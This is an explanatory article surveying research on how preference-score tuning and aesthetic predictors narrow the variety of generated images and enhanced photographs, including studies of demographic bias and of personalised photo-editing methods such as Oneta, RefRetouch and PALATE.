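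Users can make any look their default. According to 9to5Google's *Pixel 11 lets you make any Camera Look default*, a reviewer thought only four looks could be defaults until Google corrected him. The setting is hard to find, and this matters for variety because people who never change it will keep the Original look. Google has not said how many people change it.

Even if many people choose their own look, the effect on variety depends on which photographs we compare. If ten friends each choose a different look, their photographs of the same sunset will differ more than before. But each person's own album may be as uniform as ever, because the phone applies the chosen look to every photograph, whether it shows a birthday party or a mountain.

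### What makers say about their defaults

There is no public evidence that a preference predictor is responsible for the look of photos from Google's Pixel phones, although Google's researchers built one, NIMA. Google explains some of the processing behind Camera Looks, but not how its engineers settled on the Original look. HDR processing alone can account for the bright shadows and flat contrast, whether engineers adjusted it by eye or with a predictor's scores.

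Kwon and colleagues showed in a research system that a camera can be tuned with a learned score, but such a score need not make pictures brighter. *PrISM-IQA* (2026) describes a model that identifies specific faults in phone photographs, such as excessive brightness or weak contrast, and uses them to adjust an experimental camera pipeline. In one example, it made a washed-out picture darker and increased its contrast. Five people compared 20 photographs before and after tuning, and preferred the tuned version in 84 of 100 judgements. The study is tiny, but it shows why a camera's bright or flat default look isn't enough to infer that a learned score produced it.

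Chinese phone makers addressed sameness more directly in an article for the state news agency Xinhua, *当算法开始定义光影，“好看”能否被计算？* ("When algorithms begin to define light and shadow, can 'good-looking' be computed?") (Zheng and Wang, 2026). Asked the title's question, Honor's imaging team said that software can measure basic quality, such as sharpness, noise and dynamic range, but cannot compute whether a picture looks good. It said AI can learn what a user likes and recommend styles to match. Han Boxiao, who is responsible for imaging products at vivo, also rejected mass-producing a "computed" kind of beauty.

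Meitu, which makes photo-editing software, gave the most specific answer. Its chief product officer, Chen Jianyi, said sameness usually comes from relying on a single model or means of expression, not from the tool itself. He said Meitu therefore builds users' aesthetic preferences into its models and separates the models' abilities by situation. This could mean a personal model for each user or one shared model trained on everyone's choices, and the two could have opposite effects on variety. Chen did not say which he meant, and none of the companies gave Xinhua measurements of how varied their users' photographs are.

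## What image generators show about variety under a preference reward

Several teams have measured the variety of generated pictures before and after raising a preference score, but nobody has done this for enhanced photographs. Their results differ. Some training methods removed up to 40 per cent of the variety, while some methods that left the generator unchanged removed almost none.

### Raising the score and measuring the range

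A text-to-image generator turns random noise into a picture that fits a written description. Many generators remove the noise over a series of steps, and faster ones take a single step. One description can produce many pictures because different starting noise leads to a different picture.

Tuning a generator with a preference reward, as in BeautyGRPO, changes its weights so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and search for starting noise that leads to a higher-scoring picture. NICER's search is similar, but it adjusts editing controls instead of noise.

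Researchers usually measure variety by making several pictures from one description, using a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers called features, and averaging the distance between every pair. The result depends on the network, because LPIPS distances reflect visible patterns, while DINO features depend more on what a picture contains. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many different pictures a set effectively contains. To compute it, researchers divide a table of the similarities between all pairs by the number of pictures, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues.

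Suppose a generator makes four pictures of a dog, and any two are either identical (distance 0) or completely different (distance 1).

| Four pictures | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 1 | 4 |
| Two matching pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| Three the same, one different | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| All the same | 0 | 1 |

Going from four different pictures to two matching pairs cuts the average distance between pictures by a third but halves the Vendi score, so percentage losses on the two measures are not comparable.

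Some studies also report FID, which measures how much one collection's features differ from another's. FID alone does not measure variety, because turning every picture blue would make a collection very different from the original but could leave it just as varied.

### Training that narrows the pictures

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025, *DiverseGRPO*) tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, with an existing reinforcement-learning method and found that their images became less varied during training. A tuned generator prompted for a cute, beautiful young woman produced nearly the same expression from nearly the same angle each time.

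Part of their explanation is that the predictor scores each picture alone. A front view of an elephant gets the same reward whether it is the only front view or the twelfth, so training gradually shifts the generator toward whichever kind of picture scores highest on average, as in the earlier example with three looks.

The other part concerns timing. Liu and colleagues made sets of pictures that shared their early generation steps and were then generated separately. The more steps the pictures shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps, which settle the overall composition, accounted for about 66 per cent of the change in similarity. The usual KL penalty, which keeps a tuned generator close to the original, is weakest at that stage because its formula divides each change by the amount of random noise, which is greatest at the start.

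To preserve variety, Liu and colleagues add a bonus for unusual pictures. The training software groups the pictures made from one description by visual similarity and gives each picture a bonus of 0.7 × √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures and n is the size of that picture's group. If 9 of 12 elephants face the camera and 3 appear from the side, each front view gets 0.81 and each side view 1.40. A side view can then score 0.59 lower on quality and still earn the same reward as a front view. In one training run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at training step 720, and the generator kept making side views. Liu and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with one that doesn't divide by the noise and applies only to the first four denoising steps.

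| Generator and reward | Average distance, ordinary tuning | Average distance, with the remedy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 19% |
| FLUX, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 14% |

The remedy increased variety and slightly raised the quality scores. But both columns describe tuned generators, so the table doesn't show how much variety tuning removed. Liu and colleagues also left the KL penalty out of the ordinary tuning because it slowed the rise in quality, so they compared their remedy with the version most likely to collapse.

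*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison with the untuned generator. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its score from the LAION predictor. As a check, they used ImageReward, a separate predictor whose score also depends on the description.

| Method | LAION score | Average LPIPS distance | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
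| Untuned | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAS (search, no tuning) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

TDPO and DDPO use reinforcement learning, while DRaFT backpropagates the gradient of the score through the generator. Generators tuned with these three methods lost between 26 and 40 per cent of their original variety. Their average ImageReward scores also fell, which suggests over-optimisation, although these scores varied widely.

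DAV is Lee and colleagues' own method. It alternates between searching for varied, high-scoring pictures and training the generator to reproduce them. The training penalises the generator for missing any kind of picture found in the search, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on one kind. DAV lost 18 per cent of the variety while reaching the highest LAION score in the table. DAV-KL, which adds a penalty for drifting from the original generator, lost only 11 per cent, but its score rose less.

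DRaFT and DAS both reached a score of 7.22, but DAS lost no variety. It searched while making each picture and didn't change any weights. Lee and colleagues also ran a search on top of their tuned generators. With DAV, this raised the score from 8.04 to 9.18 and left the average distance at 0.53. In both cases the search raised the score without reducing variety, which suggests that the losses came from changing the weights.

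### Changing only the starting noise

Two studies from 2026 kept the generator fixed and adjusted only its starting noise. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) trained a network to correct the noise before it enters SDXL-Turbo, a one-step generator. They compared eight pictures for each of 100 descriptions, with and without the correction. With the LAION predictor as the reward, the corrected pictures kept 99.2 per cent of the original variety by LPIPS distance and 99.7 per cent by DINO distance. With ImageReward, both measures rose to about 105 per cent of the original.

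The LAION result is less reassuring than it looks, because the score rose only from 5.34 to 5.46, while Lee and colleagues' tuned generators gained between 1.4 and 2.6 points. A method that barely changes the pictures should preserve their variety. Kim and colleagues also penalise large corrections, which limits how far the pictures as a group can move from the originals.

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) reports a much larger gain. For each picture, Hwang and Sung made 200 small changes to the starting noise of a one-step version of FLUX, following the slope of the LAION score. The average LAION score rose from 5.99 to 8.91. The Vendi score for 1,125 optimised pictures was 6.97, compared with 6.42 for unoptimised pictures from the same starting noise and 6.61 for unoptimised pictures from fresh noise. The gap between the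 two unoptimised sets shows how much the Vendi score can vary without optimisation, so the rise to 6.97 is better read as no loss of variety than as a gain.

Following the slope without a safeguard makes the noise stop resembling random noise, and the generator starts to produce unrealistic pictures. The LAION score then reached only 7.01, and ImageReward fell from 0.83 to 0.41. To prevent this, Hwang and Sung reshape each update so that no frequency dominates. They divide the frequencies into blocks of 16 and set the overall strength of each block to the value expected for random noise. After every update, they apply the same correction to the noise itself. With these corrections, ImageReward ended at 0.85.

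The evidence on variety, however, consists of overall figures for pictures made from many descriptions, so differences between subjects could hide a growing similarity in style. A collection of cats, boats and mountains could keep a high Vendi score even if every picture acquired the same golden light. The collection did change, since the two unoptimised sets had an FID of 14.5 from each other, while the optimised set was more than 26 from each of them. The pictures changed as a group but stayed about as varied, as photographs would if they were all brightened by the same amount. FID can't show whether they shifted towards a common finish or different content.

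### Why the studies disagree

The size of the gain in score doesn't explain the difference. Hwang and Sung achieved the largest gain with no measured loss of variety, while TDPO had one of the smaller gains among the tuned generators and the largest loss.

Whether a method changes the generator's weights better explains the difference in variety. Tuning the weights changes the output for all starting noise at once, so noise that used to produce a side view may now produce another front view. A search works on each picture separately and can settle on a good result near that picture's starting point, so the differences between pictures largely remain. The comparison between DRaFT and DAS supports this explanation, since both began with the same generator and reached the same score.

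Penalties also affect variety. Liu and colleagues' ordinary tuning had none, and adding one to DAV reduced its loss of variety. The studies also used different generators and measures, and only some compared pictures made from the same description, so the effects of these differences are harder to separate. Search is slow, which may keep developers interested in tuning. Hwang and Sung's 200 updates took nearly four minutes per picture.

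### Changes to the people in the pictures

A search over starting noise can still narrow what the pictures show. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ReNO, an earlier method that follows the slope of a score through a one-step generator. The researchers found starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from the plain description "A photo of a doctor". They then optimised the noise for a higher score and classified the person's apparent race and gender before and after.

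With HPS as the reward, an average of 89.2 per cent of the people who did not look White at the start looked White at the end. The figures were 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP, whose score measures only how well a picture matches its description. The great majority of people who looked White at the start still did at the end. ImageReward also changed more than 39 per cent of the women into men.

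When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the process in reverse, lowering the score, the people in the pictures mostly kept their apparent race. This is evidence against the objection that the specially chosen noise was fragile and that any disturbance would have returned the generator to the kind of doctor it usually draws. The classification method is a more serious concern. It compares CLIP's features for each picture with average features from a database of portraits, and HPS is a retrained version of CLIP. Some of the measured changes could therefore be in features that people would not notice, although the paper also shows visible examples.

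Direct scoring supports the main finding. When pictures differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward tended to rank White people highest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, the predictors' scores tended to favour the gender more common in that job in US employment figures. Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures classified as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

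General measures of variety could miss such changes. If a set of pictures of doctors kept its different poses, rooms and lighting but came to show only White men, the average distance between the pictures might fall only slightly. The 99 per cent figures from Kim and colleagues therefore don't rule out a narrower range of people.

### Asking for an unattractive picture

Variety can also depend on whether a user can get an unusual picture by asking for one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The test of blurred and grainy AVA photographs described above comes from an earlier version of this paper.

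Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add requests for two to four qualities that people usually rate as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or unpleasant emotions. Each generator then made one picture from the plain caption and another from the altered one. They scored both pictures with HPSv3 against the plain caption, so a larger fall in score means that the second picture departed further from conventional beauty, as requested.

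| Generator | What it was tuned for | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX Dev | Starting point for comparison | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | Preference | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Preference | 2.8 |
| FLUX Krea | Preference, by the company Krea | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Starting point for comparison | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | Following instructions | 4.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | Preference | 2.8 |
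| SDXL | Starting point for comparison | 4.0 |
| Playground | Preference | 4.2 |
| Nano Banana | Google's general-purpose generator | 9.4 |

DanceFlux did worst. In about 64 per cent of cases, the picture it made from the altered description matched that description no better than its picture from the plain caption did. A language model made these comparisons, and its ratings agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

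Playground looks like an exception to this pattern because SDXL's ordinary pictures already scored poorly, so SDXL's scores could not drop as far. Playground's pictures from the altered descriptions still averaged 7.1, compared with 4.4 for SDXL.

FLUX Krea is the more interesting exception because it followed the requests best in its family despite preference tuning. According to Guo and colleagues, Krea's team had found systematic biases in popular aesthetic predictors and argued that averaging people's tastes produces a compromise that pleases nobody. Krea also started from a rawer version of FLUX than FLUX Dev. Guo and colleagues suggest that either this starting point or a less generalised taste kept the generator flexible, but their test can't separate the two. The result still suggests that preference tuning need not make a generator ignore unusual requests.

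Guo and colleagues then tested the predictors. They gave each one the altered description and both pictures, and measured how often it scored the matching picture higher. HPSv3 did so in only 38 per cent of pairs, worse than guessing. In one case the description specified poor lighting and heavy noise, but HPSv3 scored the polished picture 11.56 and the noisy one 0.17. HPSv2.1 was right in 57 per cent of pairs, ImageReward in 76 per cent and PickScore in 85 per cent. CLIP, which had no preference training, was right in 91 per cent, so the descriptions were not too complicated for a model of that kind.

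HPSv3 therefore clearly fails, but not every predictor does as badly. The published figures imply that the unattractive picture was the right answer in the great majority of pairs, so a program that always chose the uglier picture would also have done well. CLIP's 91 per cent may be partly a result of not measuring beauty, rather than of matching pictures closely to the request.

Real art also scored poorly. HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while the ordinary pictures from Nano Banana averaged 12.1. Across about 10,000 artworks, some predictors gave lower scores than they gave early generators' output. HPSv3 was trained mostly on generated images and photographs, so paintings are largely outside its training data. Guo and colleagues argue that, whatever the cause of the low scores, a generator trained on them would still learn to avoid such styles.

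They answer two broader objections. The first is that preference tuning keeps users safe and improves their experience. They reply that developers confuse harmful pictures with sad, ugly or disturbing ones, which have a long history in art and satire. The second is that blur and murk are simply faults, and that pleasing the majority is a sensible default. They reply that only one of their 12 qualities, clarity, could involve a technical fault, and that photographers use even blur deliberately. They add that Nano Banana makes both polished and unattractive pictures well, so a generator doesn't have to give up one for the other.

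Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably favour general taste until a user asks for something else. But many users never ask, so this default could make most pictures look alike even if the generator obeyed every unusual request.

Testing whether a generator follows requests is therefore different from testing whether its pictures vary. Nano Banana might produce a gloomy kitchen whenever someone asks for one, but make nearly the same kitchen every time. Another generator, given the same request, might produce twenty different kitchens that are all bright. Guo and colleagues measured how well generators followed requests, while Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured variety without asking for anything unusual.

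### From generated pictures to enhanced photographs

A generator can raise its score by changing who appears in a picture, where the camera stands and what is in the background. An enhancement pipeline that adjusts tone and colour keeps the scene, so it cannot give every portrait the same face or viewpoint. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, most of the variety depended on the early steps that settle composition, which the photographer has already chosen before enhancement begins. The losses of 26 to 40 per cent therefore cannot be used to estimate how much variety an enhancer would remove.

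Scoring each picture alone has the same drawback in enhancement. A bonus like Liu and colleagues' could in principle address this, but their version preserves variety in composition more than in finish. Its penalty stops after the fourth step, so a generator could keep its different viewpoints while its pictures converge on the same crisp detail.

These measures of variety transfer poorly to photo enhancement. Feature distances depend heavily on image content, so an enhancer could add the same warm tint to 500 different scenes and hardly change the average DINO distance. None of these generator studies report direct measurements of brightness, contrast or colour.

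NICER searches separately for each photograph, but this may not preserve more variety than a trained enhancer would. A search over an image generator's starting noise can reach a high score in many ways, while NICER has only eight settings to adjust. In the toy model of brightness, separate searches without a penalty still made all four photographs equally bright.

The findings about people apply most directly to systems that redraw a portrait, such as BeautyGRPO. Abdel Magid and colleagues designed their test with editing and enhancement in mind, because users of those tools expect a better picture of the same person. Adjusting exposure can't replace the person, but it can lighten dark skin, and a predictor that scores lighter-skinned people higher might encourage that. None of these studies tested for this effect on photographs.

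Ignoring a user's wishes also does less harm in an editor that keeps the original file. A photographer who wanted the dark, grainy version can undo the automatic edit or move the sliders back, if they notice the change.

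## Ways to keep more than one look

An enhancement pipeline can produce several looks if people can steer the edit, pick from a menu of styles, teach the software their own taste, or describe the result they want. Developers can also change the objective, for instance by penalizing large adjustments more or adding a bonus for rare results like the one Liu and colleagues used for image generators. Those changes require no effort from the user, but by themselves they still give everyone the same edit of a given photograph.

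### Steering the edit by hand

NICER can run on its own, but users can also set the sliders before the search, move them while it runs, lock some of them, stop the search early or correct the result. Moving a slider can lead the search to a different peak in the score, and so to a different look, as in the earlier example of the backlit portrait.

Fischer and colleagues tested these options on one starting photograph. Some people chose more saturated results, while others liked strong contrast or a slight tint. In all, 97.9 per cent preferred their result to the original, and 68.1 per cent preferred a route with at least one automatic step. The researchers don't say how many people took part, but the percentages would fit 46 and 32 people out of 47.

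The 97.9 per cent is far above the 53.7 per cent for NICER's fully automatic edits, which is unsurprising because people who can keep trying rarely finish with a picture they like less than the one they started with. The 68.1 per cent is weaker evidence for automation than it seems. Fischer and colleagues illustrate one set of possible routes with nine results, three made by hand alone and six with an automatic step. Someone picking one of those nine at random would choose a route with an automatic step 67 per cent of the time.

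The study did not compare NICER with ordinary sliders, so the benefit may come from the sliders rather than from the preference score. It also did not measure how much people's results differed. An automatic search could even undo those differences, for example by moving contrast towards +20 both for a user who had set it to −40 and for one who had set it to +40.

Steering also takes effort on every photograph. In *Quality-guided Skin Tone Enhancement for Portrait Photography*, Gao, Duan and colleagues (2024) reduce the work to choosing one number. They made 13 versions of each of 85 portraits, varying the skin colour, and 20 people with photographic expertise rated each version against the original. The enhancer learns to reproduce the version that received a given average rating, so its user can choose a rating to get a slight improvement or a large one.

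Like ATune's dial, this one sets how much the picture improves but not in which direction, so when a warmer and a cooler version have the same average rating, the enhancer will tend to blend them. Gao and colleagues also discarded some strongly adjusted versions before the ratings began because they expected people to disagree about them, though they accepted that some raters might have rated them highly. Someone who would have loved one of those versions may find no setting that produces it.

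### Several experts in one network

Most retouching networks learn only from expert C's edits. If expert B gives an evening photograph an average brightness of 90 and expert C gives it 120, a network trained on C's edits learns to produce 120, and its training counts B's version as off by 30. Training on both experts' edits would bring back the yellow apple problem, because the network would learn to produce 105, the average of the two.

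*Oneta* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the compromise by specifying which expert's edit the network should produce. Each expert has a style token, a list of numbers that the network takes as input along with the photograph. Training on expert B's edits adjusts B's token and the shared network, but not expert C's token. The user changes the style by switching tokens.

Oneta predicts 16 numbers from the photograph and the token. Ten mix basic curves into one curve that gives every brightness level a new value, and the other six set a colour correction. One network holds 30 tokens. Eight are for retouchers, five from FiveK and three from the portrait collection PPR10K. The rest are for other tasks, such as removing haze or correcting underwater pictures.

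Sharing one network reduces accuracy somewhat. On the FiveK experts, Oneta's peak signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.4 to 1.7 decibels below that of the better of two networks trained on one expert at a time. On the PPR10K experts it was 3.1 to 4.7 decibels lower, or roughly two to three times the squared error. With the best possible curve and colour correction for each photograph, Oneta's two adjustments would reach at least 29 decibels for every retoucher, but Oneta reached between 21 and 26. Most of the error therefore comes from predicting what a particular retoucher would do, rather than from the limits of the adjustments.

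A network that predicts individual retouchers imperfectly might also make their styles too similar. To see how much of their variety the network preserves, one could compare the average difference between Oneta's five versions of a photograph with the average difference between the FiveK retouchers' own versions. Kim and colleagues compare each version only with the matching expert's edit. They also show that users can blend two tokens to get an intermediate style, or apply several in turn.

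The number of styles a menu needs depends on how people's tastes are grouped. In *Collaborative Personalization of Image Enhancement*, Caicedo, Kapoor and Kang (2011) had 336 people on a crowdsourcing site each edit 20 photographs from a set of 200. The researchers predicted people's settings best when they sorted the people into three groups, which differed mainly in how much contrast they liked. However, using three groups instead of one reduced the error in the predicted settings by only about 1 per cent. People could change just five settings, and the researchers caution that more settings or more users might produce different groups.

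The three groups were similar in age, sex and education, so these details could not be used to infer someone's group. But an app might need only a few examples of the person's edits. After a new user had edited as few as two photographs, the program predicted that person's edits better than the automatic tools in Picasa and Windows Live Photo Gallery did.

### Learning from a person's earlier edits

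*Personalization of Image Enhancement* (Kang, Kapoor and Lischinski, 2010) describes an early system that learned one person's taste. Fourteen colleagues and acquaintances, none of them photography experts, each edited 25 photographs, which took 25 to 45 minutes. The program showed eight variations of the current picture, and the user clicked the best. This repeated until the user preferred the current picture to all eight, so users did not have to understand the controls.

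To enhance a new photograph, the system first corrects its white balance and contrast, then finds the most similar of the 25 photographs the user adjusted and copies its settings. The researchers could not ask anyone to edit thousands of pictures to teach the system which photographs need similar treatment, so they used the settings an automatic tool chose for 5,000 photographs. The system's measure of similarity is therefore based on that tool's choices rather than people's.

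Each person then compared versions of 20 new photographs. They preferred the result based on their own edits 57.1 per cent of the time and the result based on another participant's edits 28.2 per cent of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. For each person, the researchers had picked another participant whose edits were neither unusually similar to that person's nor unusually different. This is good evidence that tastes differ in a stable way, because people made the training edits and the later choices separately, and random choices would not have favoured the results based on their own edits.

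*RefRetouch* (Weldengus, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same plan with neural networks. An encoder takes a photograph before and after an edit and summarises the change in 2,048 numbers. A small decoder then uses the summary to recolour the photograph one pixel at a time. Because the decoder receives only each pixel's colour, the summary has to describe changes of tone and colour rather than the scene. The researchers trained both parts on 95,000 pictures edited with 800 free Lightroom presets, so the system can use a new person's edits without further training.

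For a new photograph, RefRetouch normally finds the three most similar originals among those the user has already edited. It then blends the summaries of those edits, giving more weight to closer matches. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

Weldengus and colleagues tested RefRetouch on three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, every photograph in a group had the same preset. With one example, RefRetouch reached 29.1 decibels, with about a third of the squared error of the best competing method. The second task used groups of portraits that an expert had edited to match, and RefRetouch reached 22.5 decibels with one example and 25.3 with six. The third used 20, 50 or 100 of a retoucher's edits of unrelated photographs, which is closest to an ordinary user's history. With 100 FiveK edits, RefRetouch reached 23.3 decibels, compared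 with 22.7 and 22.5 for two networks trained on the same edits. On PPR10K, one of those networks did slightly better than RefRetouch.

The researchers also varied how many of the past FiveK edits they blended. The table gives the results in decibels.

| Past edits available | Nearest one | Nearest three | Nearest five | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.4 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
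| 100 | 21.9 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 21.9 |

With 100 edits available, blending all of them left about 54 per cent more squared error than blending the nearest five. A single average look describes even one retoucher poorly, as Retoucher C's average tone curve also showed. Choosing past photographs with similar tone and colour worked much better than choosing ones with similar subjects, scoring 23.3 decibels against 21.0.

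These results measure how close a picture is to a retoucher's edit, not whether people like it. The study with 40 viewers tested a different use of RefRetouch, copying the look of a single finished picture. The researchers also picked past edits that covered a wide range of tones and colours, whereas a real user who had edited only 100 beach photographs would have no good match for a photograph of a candlelit dinner. RefRetouch also recolours the whole picture by one rule, so it can't learn that someone always brightens faces but leaves the background dark.

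### Learning a personal score

Another approach personalises the preference score used to pick the final version, without changing the editor. *PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meitu, adds three scores: one shared by everyone, one for a group of people with similar taste, and a small correction for the individual. The correction takes up only 512 bytes, and the software learns it from a few rankings.

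Suppose three retouches of a portrait have shared scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If a user's group adds 0.1 to the second and the user's own correction adds another 0.1, its score rises to 0.7 and that user gets the second retouch. Other users would still get the first.

Twenty-five volunteers each ranked three expert retouches of 1,000 portraits. For volunteers and portraits kept out of training, PALATE correctly picked the retouch a person preferred from a pair 72.8 per cent of the time. The best general predictor, PickScore, did so 58.1 per cent of the time, and two others did worse than guessing, at 38.3 and 43.7 per cent. But PickScore was designed for generated pictures, so part of PALATE's lead may come from training on retouched portraits rather than from personalisation. The volunteers also ranked the retouches under five aesthetic styles. If the researchers assigned those styles, some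 of the differences between volunteers came from the instructions.

Choosing between pictures is easier than editing them. For *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* (2026), 767 people each made about 70 comparisons in a session they were told would take 10 to 20 minutes. The collection also includes repeated choices by the same people, which researchers need to tell taste from indifference.

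### A score that depends on the request

In *RETOUCHIQ*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a multimodal language model to edit photographs in Lightroom according to written instructions. A general preference score would be a poor reward, because an edit that suits "moody" may not suit "make it pop". Their reward model, also a multimodal language model, therefore reads the instruction and writes criteria for that particular edit before scoring the result.

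The reward model first learned from pairs in which a person's edit was the good example and a deliberately spoiled copy was the bad one. Many of the spoiled copies had a single fault, such as wrong exposure, whereas the automatic editor's results often combined several changes. The researchers therefore retrained the reward model with the automatic editor's results as the bad examples, used it to retrain the editor, and kept alternating between the two. The retrained reward model distinguished people's edits from the automatic editor's more accurately, and it produced a better editor.

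The table gives overall scores on 300 requests from real editing histories.

| How the editor learned | Improving quality | Changing style | Editing one area |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people's edits only | 6.69 | 7.00 | 6.40 |
| Also rewarded by fixed rules | 6.87 | 7.04 | 6.51 |
| Also rewarded by the reward model | 7.51 | 7.31 | 6.65 |

The reward model helped in all three tasks, most of all with general quality. But an AI model, GLM-4.5V, scored the results, and no people rated them. The same model had written the training instructions by guessing from the photographs and settings what each person had wanted, so it may favour edits that fit its own reading of a request.

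Wu and colleagues did not measure variety either, and their training could reduce it. They argue that many different edits can satisfy one request, but the retraining always treats the person's edit as better than the editing model's. If someone answered a request for autumn colours with a golden tint, and the editing model produced an equally good muted brown, the reward model would learn to score the brown version lower. Training only on pairs where viewers clearly preferred one edit would avoid this.

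### Different users, similar albums

The remedies do not deal equally well with the three kinds of narrowing.

| Remedy | Different users | One user's photographs | Looks over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | Can differ | Can differ if the user steers each edit | Users can recreate an old look |
| Menu of styles | Differ if people choose differently | May share the chosen style | Old styles last if developers keep them |
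| Personal style or score | Can differ | May become more alike | May repeat the software's past choices |
| Score for each request | Differ if requests differ | May become alike if requests repeat | Not tested |

As with Camera Looks, personalisation can make different users' photographs less alike while making each person's own photographs more alike. In this invented example, Anna likes darker pictures than Ben, and both edit the same two photographs. The numbers are average brightness.

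| | Dusk street | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 180 |
| Anna, same result every time | 90 | 90 |
| Ben, same result every time | 150 | 150 |
| Anna, same change every time | 45 | 165 |
| Ben, same change every time | 75 | 195 |

A system that learns the final look each person likes gives Anna and Ben different albums, but removes all the differences between photos in the same album. Learning the change each person makes to a photo preserves those differences, so the beach photo stays 120 levels brighter than the street photo.

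RefRetouch copies changes when it has photographs from before and after an edit. When it has only a finished picture to imitate, it works out the change that would give the new photograph that picture's look, so a dark photograph and a bright one both move towards the same result. *RETOUCHLLM* (Moon, Miles and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes several trial edits and keeps the one whose tone and colour best match the average of the user's reference pictures. Using the same references for every photograph would pull a whole album towards one look. In their experiments, Moon and colleagues chose references with content similar to the photograph, which reduces this risk.

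*PerTouch* (2025) stores a user's preferences separately for different kinds of scene. That would keep Anna's night street photos distinct from her beach photos, though her night street photos could still come to look alike.

A system that learns from past edits is harder to keep from changing over time because, like the personal profiles sold to photographers, it may eventually learn mostly from its own output. Keeping hand-made edits separate and giving them more weight would limit this. With a menu, a developer can preserve old looks more directly by leaving last year's automatic style on the list when a new one replaces it.

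### People who keep the default

Optional styles change nothing for people who never open the menu. On a camera with ten looks, like the Pixel 11, two random users would have the same look 10 per cent of the time if every look were equally popular. If half of users kept the default and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the figure would be 28 per cent. If 90 per cent kept the default, it would be 81 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there were no menu.

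There appears to be no published figure for how often people change the automatic look of a phone camera or photo editor. A developer could measure this by counting how many people switch styles, how many switch back, and how many adjust an automatic edit before saving it. Keeping the default would not prove that people like it, since some may not know they have a choice and others may not care enough to make one.

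Kang and colleagues provide some early evidence of how much people lose by keeping a shared default. Their participants preferred the version based on their own taste to Windows Live Photo Gallery's automatic edit by 50.4 to 39.3 per cent. Against Picasa's, the margin was only 44.7 to 41.8, which could easily be chance. A good shared default may therefore satisfy people nearly as well as a simple model of their own taste, and better than a model of someone else's. But the comparison probably understates the value of personalisation, because the researchers thought their basic correction was weaker than Picasa's. They suggested applying personal adjustments to Picasa's result instead, but did not test this.

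Developers could also ask new users to make a choice during set-up. Caicedo and colleagues' program improved on the shared tools after two edited photographs, so this might take a new user only a minute or two, compared with the 25 to 45 minutes it took Kang and colleagues' participants. To test whether this helps, a developer could ask a random half of new users to choose, then compare how much the photographs vary in each half and how often people undo the automatic edit.
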